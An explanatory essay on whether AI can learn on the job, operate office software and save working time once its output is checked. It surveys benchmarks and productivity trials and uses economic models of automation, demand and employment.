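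In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models rehearse skills such as browsing the web or building a financial model in Excel. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel accepted this but thought it missed the point, because the training would have to fit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task in the same laboratory would need its own training. He argues that people are valuable because employers don't have to build separate training for each of these tasks.

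Patel added that the companies' spending suggests they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. If they did, training models to use Excel in advance would be a waste of money. The companies could answer that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, and Patel agrees for browsers and spreadsheets. His objection applies to skills specific to one company, or even to one person's work on one day.

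### What a model keeps from one session to the next

An LLM's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers normally freeze the weights before release. Further training on new material can suddenly destroy old knowledge, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, points out that freezing also has a safety benefit, since users could otherwise teach a public model to be racist.

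Developers have several ways to work around frozen weights. The simplest is to enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 25 novels. A long context keeps the exact wording of every correction, but it eventually fills up, and a new session starts empty unless the scaffold loads the old text again.

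When a session grows too long, some agents replace the record of it with a summary and continue from that. The summary keeps the main decisions but omits many of the reasons for them. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out why they had made it.

Agents can also store notes or past conversations in a database and search it later, a method called retrieval. This suits facts such as a customer's address or the firm's refund policy. It fails if the agent doesn't search when it should, or if the search misses the right passage. Transformer compares such an agent to the main character in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes.

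Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training it further on examples of the work. A popular version, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. This protects the model's existing knowledge and takes little compute, but it works better for small adjustments than for large new skills. Somebody also has to collect the examples, and Patel says employers avoid that effort by hiring a person.

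### What changed in 2026

According to Transformer, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In practice, the main change in products has been better note-taking. Agents such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex now keep memories and reusable instructions, called skills, and can choose what to save.

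It is hard to tell whether such notes amount to learning, because a strong model may do well without them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated history and once with a fresh start on every problem. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have deliberately obscure names. It earns a higher score for needing fewer trial searches, so it should do better as it works out what the names mean. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. The researchers measured

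normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory, only the full history in its context window. It gained 25.4%, meaning experience gave it about a quarter of the improvement it could have made. With a notepad, the same model gained 18.2%. A more elaborate system, which kept a playbook of lessons for GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost twice as much to run as the best system. Notes often led agents to false generalisations, and agents held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

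Notes work better when the feedback is exact and the same problem comes back. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated banking requests, giving them each request four times. After a failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote down a rule for that situation. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate over the four rounds was 39.7% with this memory and 24.8% without it. Mistral Large reached 2.6 times its baseline when it saw corrections and 1.6 times when it learned only whether it had succeeded. Each model also improved when it read the other's notes, so a firm could keep its notes when it changed supplier. Employees of the company that makes the memory system wrote the paper. Because the requests were repeated, an agent with the answer in its notes needed only to recognise the request. The experiment therefore supports the use of notes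 for recurring cases, but is weak evidence that an agent can acquire a skill from them.

Other researchers have gone back to changing the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several approaches and finds that compressing the context reduces computation but does little to improve a model's ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best when facts had changed, but it was sensitive to unreliable feedback.

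In his June post, Patel imagined a model that takes some general feedback, invents practice problems and trains itself on them, but he said this "just sounds really hard". The closest experiment to this came in November. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on small models that a firm could run itself. The agent does a task once and receives one evaluation from a simulated user. Later, when the computer is free, it attempts the task seven more times in separate copies of the workspace. An unchanged copy of the original model uses the user's feedback to write a marking scheme and grade these attempts. Training then adjusts the agent's weights to favour the better attempts.

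After 1,800 AI research tasks, the model Gemma 4 E4B scored 41.2 out of 100 on similar tasks it had not seen, up from 21.3. On office tasks the rise was smaller, from 40.2 to 46.8. Its average score on general tests barely changed, so it had not suffered catastrophic forgetting. A standard RL method that used only the original attempt reached 37.0 on research tasks, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on the extra practice. Much of the benefit came within the first 500 tasks, but that is far more feedback than a manager would expect to give a new employee. The models were small and started from low scores, and no real person supplied the feedback.

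Some researchers want more fundamental changes. Google's Nested Learning design changes some weights quickly and others slowly, so that new lessons need not erase old ones. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He said a system with human-like learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is more confident. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

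In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel repeated the saxophone argument against agents that pass text files from one session to the next. He added that a separate model for each customer could be expensive to run. A provider serves a set of weights efficiently only when thousands of requests use it at the same time; for one large model he put the number at more than 2,400. A big company might generate that much traffic for its own version of a model. A version for a single user might need over 100 times as much computing per answer, unless the personal changes fit into a small add-on, as in low-rank adaptation. Even if the research succeeds, small firms may have to wait longer than big ones for an AI that learns their business.

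### Is the gap one of kind or of degree?

In a reply to Patel's June post on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of it, including the rough date of 2032 and the doubt that 2025's models could automate most office work. But he rejected the idea that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He suggested that an employee mostly learns by noticing what went well or badly, sometimes with a colleague's help, and adjusting. RL does the same thing less well, because models need many more examples to learn the same lesson (low sample efficiency) and are worse at judging their own work, especially once they are trained on rewards based on that judgement. Both can improve gradually, so useful learning may not require a single breakthrough.

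The November experiment fits Greenblatt's account quite well. The model learned from feedback and its own grading, as he had described, but it needed hundreds of examples and graded itself too generously. The researchers had to keep the user's scores separate from the model's when they compared attempts, because mixing them would have distorted the training.

Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most work. In mid-2025, agents could not match a software engineer who had three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. The Remote Labor Index supports him, because its freelancers had the same written brief as the AI. A lack of months of experience with the client therefore can't explain the AI's failures. Models have since become much better at software. As these basic failures become rarer, the inability to learn a particular workplace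 should matter more.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks developers can solve most of Patel's problem without new learning methods. He calls it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expects that an agent with all his published articles, labelled by topic and performance, could give useful advice about the next one. This seems plausible when good records exist, but less so for what an editor notices and never writes down. The weak results for stored notes on Continual Learning Bench also suggest that supplying the information is not enough.

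Another objection is that a model needn't learn each job from scratch. An AI company could fine-tune a general model for law, then for one country's law, then for one large firm and finally for one department. Long context and retrieval would then only need to supply the remaining details. Firms do little of this, the argument goes, because a better general model arrives before the investment pays off. If progress stalled, specialising models would become worthwhile, and AI could do much of that work. Patel's podcast might be too small and unusual to justify the effort, but AI could transform the economy without automating every niche role. More than a quarter of current jobs could disappear this way even if total employment fell by less, because some displaced workers would find other jobs.

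Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about dates. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to write software better than any human by early 2028, which he thought roughly equivalent to Patel's tax test. AI would then speed up AI research, so an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 could arrive within months. Until then, companies could retrain their models on data from real jobs weekly and eventually daily, which would be clumsy but effective.

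Patel thinks an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn is very unlikely to discover how to give machines that ability. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this argument, because models with frozen weights found proofs that experts had sought for decades, but they don't refute it. A proof checker gives a quick and certain answer, whereas an experiment on learning at work takes longer and its results are harder to judge.

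A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replied that many copies of a model could make up for slow learning by sharing their experience. Suppose AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies are doing that job and sharing what happens. Together they would learn it ten times as fast as one person. The reader added that this would fail for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. The same limit applies less severely to the biologist's slides, since only a few copies would ever work in her laboratory.

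Specialisation and shared learning therefore work best for skills that many employers need. How far they can replace learning on the job depends on how much of the job is specific to one workplace, which may be very little for using bookkeeping software but a great deal for working in a laboratory or on a podcast.

### Operating software made for people

Even an agent that knew a firm well would have to use its software. Programmers can work largely through typed commands, which suit LLMs, but many other jobs require programs with windows, menus and buttons. To use these programs, an agent receives a picture of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, then repeats this with a new picture. An office task can take hundreds of these steps, and a click in the wrong place may change something without the agent noticing.

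When Patel wrote his June 2025 post, Douglas and Bricken were forecasting that agents would reliably handle requests such as "Go do my taxes" by the end of 2026. The agent would search emails and orders, request missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Patel gave three reasons for expecting this to take longer. First, an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes each round of training slow and expensive. Second, the internet supplied vast amounts of text for training LLMs, but no comparable record of people using computers. Third, even ideas that look simple afterwards take years to get right, as with the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained at scale to reason through problems with checkable answers.

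The evidence from 2026 so far favours Patel. In July, agents on the Remote Labor Index were still worst at operating professional design programs. That is a harder test than filing taxes, since it often involves judging shapes in three dimensions.

Employers can sometimes avoid the problem because many programs have an application programming interface (API), which lets other software control them with text commands. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in 89 professional roles, supplies 19 simulated workplace applications that agents operate this way. A firm may not need an agent that can use a mouse if all its systems have APIs, but it probably does if it depends on old or highly visual programs.

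### Reliability over many steps

An agent is more likely to fail at a long task because each step is another chance to make an error. If it gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error spoils the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9%, it completes them about 90% of the time. An agent that seems almost perfect in a short demonstration can therefore fail most long assignments. Improvement can also look sudden, because cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

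People often make mistakes but still finish long projects because they notice and fix many of them. Agents can do the same. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. If it catches and fixes 99 in 100, it completes the task about 99% of the time. Catching more mistakes can therefore improve reliability as much as making fewer.

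This works better when errors are visible and reversible. When a program crashes, the programmer sees an error message and can restore the previous version, but there is no error message for a misjudged paragraph, and an agent can't unsend an email to a customer. Greenblatt's point about self-checking therefore matters within a single task as well as for learning between tasks.

The Continual Learning Exam shows how quickly failures can add up. Each of its 120 tasks is a chain of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. To pass, its work must satisfy every item on an expert's checklist, which averages 27 items. In one chain, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a fault, adapts the fix, proves that the result is secure and writes a notice for customers. Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the median pass rate on the first assignment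 was 62.5%, and the median share of chains completed was 8.3%. If an agent had an independent 62.5% chance of passing each assignment, it would complete about 9.5% of chains, which is close to the observed median.

Those figures already include a second attempt. An agent that failed an assignment could learn which part of the checklist it had failed and submit once more. The second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and by 13.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed 23.3% of the chains. Later assignments were meant to reward experience from earlier ones, but they also had longer checklists. The researchers did not run the agents with their stored notes erased before each chain, so it is unclear how much the experience helped.

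Models also seem to fail on some tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a requirement they misunderstand or a tool they can't use. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model that succeeded half the time on tasks of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 300 hours. Redwood Research expected such a model to reach 90% only on tasks that take hours or days, even for software that is easy to check. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks a model will fail has to check its work on all of them.

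## How much working time does AI save once its output is checked?

Explaining a task to a model and checking its output both take working time. Delegating to AI saves labour only if this takes less time in total than a person would need to produce the usable part of the output themselves.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose a task takes a person t minutes. Instructing the model takes a minutes, checking the result takes c minutes, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the person does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then

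a + c + (1 − p) × t,

which is less than t only when a + c < p × t.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and delegating it to AI takes 5 minutes of instructions and 15 minutes of checking. If half the results are usable and the person redoes the rest, delegation takes 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes on average, which saves 10 minutes. If only 30% are usable, it takes 5 + 15 + 42 = 62 minutes, 2 minutes longer than doing the task without AI. Delegation breaks even when one in three results is usable.

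A model that usually fails can still save time on long work. Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. At that success rate, handing over a project of that length saves time if instructing and checking take less than about 4.7 hours. The formula also assumes that a failed result is worthless. If the person in the 30% case could repair a bad draft in half an hour instead of starting again, the average time would fall from 62 minutes to 41.

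OpenAI's researchers did a similar calculation for their own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Tasks in its public subset took experts 404 minutes on average, and assessing a model's version took 109 minutes. The researchers counted a result as usable only if graders preferred it to the expert's own work. The table shows how many times faster each way of working would be than an expert working unaided.

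| Model | Share of results preferred to the expert's | Model's time only | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert who reviewed its work and redid the failures would finish only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. With GPT-4o, the expert would lose time, and would lose even more by asking it to try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, another attempt is worthwhile under the same condition as the first, which is that the model's time plus the review time (a + c) is less than the chance of success times the time the expert would take alone (p × t).

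These figures probably understate the savings. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 results that had lost, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar", so many did not need to be completely redone. Newer models also produce usable work more often. But *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that review limits the savings. Even if every GPT-5 result were usable, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, and the speedup could not exceed 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times. If 80% were usable, the speedup would be about 2.1 times. Review would then take up more than half of the remaining time, so beyond that point faster review would help more than a faster model.

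### What checking costs

Checking is quickest when a machine can do most of it. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can run them on new code in seconds, although the tests won't show whether colleagues will find the code easy to maintain. Checking a figure is also quick if the model links to the page it came from. Checking a summary of a long contract can take almost as long as writing one, because the checker has to read the contract to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important. When checking takes almost as long as doing the task, delegation can't save much time however good the model is, unless the person skips some of the checking.

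People also find it harder to check work they didn't do. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program with a chatbot and another without. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. They worked 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Participants had written the other program much faster with the chatbot, but they later lost part of the time saved because they needed longer to understand the code.

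The more harm a missed error would do, the more checking is worth doing. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six. The careless analyst spends 28 minutes less on the brief, but somebody else will have to deal with the errors.

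Lijo turns this into a model of checking. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a worker who looks for an error that is there takes κ minutes on average to find it. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having missed it is e^(−V/κ), so the share of drafts that go out with an error is q × e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error takes R minutes, and a missed one costs D minutes later. Another minute of checking stops being worthwhile once the share of drafts going out with an error falls to

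κ ÷ (D − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, that is about 0.85%. This expression does not include the model's own error rate q, so as long as AI makes errors in more than 0.85% of drafts, a better model lets a careful worker finish sooner but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time drops from about 12 minutes to less than one. Below 0.85%, checking is no longer worthwhile. But to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, someone would first have to check about 350 similar drafts and find no errors.

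Real workers may not know how often a model is wrong, and they can trust it too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately gave consultants a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the 11.5 minutes saved outweighed the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

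### Experiments with support staff and programmers

The best-known evidence that AI raises productivity in a real workplace comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool in stages, so they could compare agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The tool suggested replies during a chat, and the agent could use, change or ignore them. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. According to Lijo's summary of the results, less-skilled agents gained 30% and the quality of their work improved, while the most skilled gained little or nothing and their quality slipped slightly. This is an easy case in terms of the formula, because the tool read the conversation by itself, so a was close to zero, and an agent could judge a suggested sentence in seconds.

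By contrast, AI slowed experienced programmers down in a trial by METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon estimates. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large, public software projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. On those tasks, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own times, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

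These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their code so well that t was low, and their projects had strict standards, which lowers p and raises c. The result is also weak evidence about individual tasks. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

METR started a new trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI saved time, but the interval for each group includes zero. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

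METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

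Most of these problems leave out tasks on which AI saves a lot of time, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than the estimate, though how much larger is unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6% and gets about 20% after adding back the missing developers and tasks, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. The first trial also had some selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

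### What happens when an agent does the work

An AI agent can save more time than a tool that suggests replies, because nobody has to work alongside it, but it can also waste more when it fails. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries. An algorithm alerted the worker to step in when it detected a problem, and the worker could also step in unprompted.

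The AI agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and these were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by people. In another 44%, the algorithm called in a worker because the problem was beyond the agent, and those chats took 19.1% longer than if a person had handled them from the start. Chats in which it called in a worker because the customer was frustrated took 40.8% longer, and those customers were more likely to come back with the same problem. Overall, AI made the standard enquiries 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Chat length is only a rough guide to labour, because these workers handle about three chats at once.

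*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found a similar loss of time in office work when people handed whole pieces of work to AI. They were 17.7% slower, mostly because of the time they spent verifying and debugging the output. People who used AI to help with parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster.

Trials with newer tools are more favourable, at least on work that people can judge quickly. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with another person or an AI agent. Teams with AI produced 50% more ads per worker, and independent raters preferred their text.

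Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested a tool that turns written requests into working designs. They asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three edits to a social media app, and let a randomly chosen half of each group use the tool. A moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that the design matched a reference picture, so the time included corrections. Among those who finished, people with the tool were about 20% faster. Managers accounted for most of the time saved, and designers had no statistically significant saving overall. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, so the weak result for professional designers is more persuasive than the overall speedup.

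### Why people feel faster than they are

In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Much of the evidence on productivity consists of people's impressions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that half of the measures of time relied on people's perceptions. Even the objective measures varied so much that the reviewers could usually compare only whether work got faster or slower, not by how much.

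One likely reason for the gap is that AI removes the part of a task that feels most like work. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers thought they spent less time writing code, while their effort had shifted towards checking. Writing instructions, waiting and reading are done in short stretches that are easy to forget. Some of the work falls on other people, such as the colleague who reviews the code.

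AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose a programmer spends an hour using an agent to build a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the chart was worth only two hours of work, nobody would have made it without AI, and the real gain is one hour rather than the nine the programmer may feel they saved. METR (2026) faced this kind of problem when one of its researchers used an LLM to estimate how long tasks in 5,305 coding-agent transcripts would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups for seven staff members ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a loose upper bound on the true gain.

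In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the value of their work as well as its speed. Respondents thought AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. METR warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. But even an error as large as the one in its first trial, about 40 percentage points, would still leave some gain if respondents reported a doubling.

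### From one task to a working week

The time AI saves on one task is a smaller percentage of a person's whole working week. An analyst might spend eight hours of a 40-hour week writing reports. If AI is suitable for half of that work and saves 40% of the time on it after allowing for checking, the analyst saves 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. Meetings, phone calls and the other reports take as long as before.

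The same thing happened at Alibaba. The standard enquiries that the agent could handle made up only 5.8% of chats, so making them 16.8% shorter would have shortened the average chat by about 1%. The average chat actually became 3.2% shorter, because workers who had fewer routine chats switched away from their other customers less often and served them slightly faster.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed a much larger group of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports an average time saving of 3%. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* gives the figure among users as 2.8%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week.

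Workers estimated these savings themselves, so the true figure could be lower. But the survey dates from late 2024, when few people used agents, and some workplaces were already well ahead of the average. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a revised version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day in workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff to use them.

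### Where the saved time goes

When Humlum and Vestergaard asked the Danish workers who used chatbots what they did with the time they saved, 85% said they moved on to other tasks, about 30% said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks (they could give more than one answer). Their recorded working hours did not measurably change.

Some of the time went into work that AI had created. At employers that actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Across the whole survey, 35% of new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or checking that AI was used ethically and within the rules.

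Saved time can also turn into more output, as it did at one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company, whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The number per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026. The changes had also become larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours contributed, but extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

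The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not undo or repair accepted changes more often than before, which suggests that the lighter checking had not yet done visible damage. However, the study covered the code only until April 2026, and some faults take longer to appear.

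AI can also create extra work for people who don't use it. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had added to their workload, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of them.

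## If AI can do most of a job's tasks, why might the job survive?

Most of the Danish workers who saved time with chatbots spent it on other parts of their jobs. In May 2026 Dario Amodei applied the same idea to far larger savings, suggesting that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend the time understanding clients and testing strategies. But he adds that the lawyers might instead have less work, in which case the firm would need fewer of them.

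### When one bad task spoils the job

An exposure score of 90% does not mean that 90% of a job will disappear. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that adding up a job's tasks to estimate how much of it will disappear makes sense only if the tasks are separable, so that automating one has no effect on the value of the others. In many jobs, the tasks are not separable. For example, a wedding planner's other arrangements lose much of their value if there is no venue.

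In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory multiplies the quality of each task together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. David Autor applied the theory to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

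*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for the worker's limited time. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity multiplied by the hours spent on it. Output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. The firm can rent a machine to do a task at a fixed quality, and the worker then divides the same total hours among the remaining tasks.

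Suppose a job has ten tasks, the worker has ten hours, and a is 1. Working by hand, the worker spends an hour on each task, so every quality is 1 and output is 1. If machines do nine of the tasks at quality m, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last one and raise its quality to 10. Output is then

10 × m⁹,

which is greater than 1 only if m is above about 0.77. The machines can be more than a fifth worse than the worker at every task they take over, and the result still improves, because the worker does the last task so much better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

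The tenfold improvement in the last task depends on quality rising in proportion to time, which is rarely true for long. A lawyer's tenth hour on a strategy probably adds less than the first. If quality rises with the square root of time, ten hours of attention make the last task about 3.2 times as good, and m has to exceed 0.88 for output to rise. If extra time adds nothing, the machines have to match the worker on average just to keep output from falling.

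| Machine quality (worker by hand = 1) | Output if quality is proportional to time | Output if quality rises with the square root of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| 1.0 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

People may also fail to use the freed attention well. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, Deena Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which one group of breast-screening specialists read X-rays with computer prompts and another read the same films without them. The doctors with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. Many of those with prompts seemed to assume that a film was clean if the computer had not marked it. The prompts were primitive by today's standards, but the trial suggests that people don't necessarily concentrate harder when a machine shares the work.

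The O-ring model also predicts that firms will automate several tasks at once. In the ten-task job with proportional quality and machines exactly as good as the worker (m = 1), automating one task raises output from 1 to about 2.6, because the worker has slightly more time for each of the other nine. Automating six raises it to about 39. If each machine cost three units of output, a firm would not buy just one, but it would buy six. A seventh machine would reduce output, because a worker with two and a half hours for each of the last four tasks does them better than a machine. A firm may therefore pass up the first useful tool, then adopt several at once when others become available.

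Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise while automation is partial, because the remaining human work multiplies the value of everything else. They conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job, because the worker contributes more than before but the firm has an alternative and can bargain harder.

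Jobs with few tasks offer less of this protection. In Imas's hypothetical example, automating one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm has much more reason to pay if this is the last task that needs a person, because it saves the whole salary, than if 19 other tasks still need one and it saves only part of that person's time. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but do seven or eight different things. A reader of the article concluded that the consultants might become more and more valuable until only one or two tasks were left, and then lose their jobs suddenly.

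### Will customers buy ten times as much?

A lawyer could use the hours that AI frees to do better work for the same clients, as in the O-ring example, or to serve more clients, but can't use the same hour for both. If each lawyer serves ten times as many clients, the number of lawyers needed depends on how much demand grows when the price falls.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold, the price falls to a tenth of its old level, and e stays constant. Sales then rise by a factor of 10ᵉ. Each worker produces ten times as much, so dividing by ten gives

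new employment ÷ old employment = 10^(e − 1).

If the elasticity e is 0.5, sales roughly triple and employment falls to 32% of its old level. If e is 1, employment doesn't change, and if e is 1.5, employment more than triples. So if the extra productivity goes into producing more, Amodei's suggestion that everyone moves to the remaining 10% of the job requires an elasticity of at least 1.

Keeping everyone employed requires a much higher elasticity of demand if the price falls by less than the labour needed per unit. Suppose wages make up half of a firm's costs and its other costs stay the same. A tenfold rise in output per worker then cuts the cost of the product by only 45%. If the price fell by as much, an elasticity of 1 would raise sales by 82%, but employment would still fall to 18% of its old level. Preventing any job losses would take an elasticity of nearly 4. Firms that kept some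 of the savings as profit would need even fewer workers. But if AI also made the product better, new customers might want it even at the old price.

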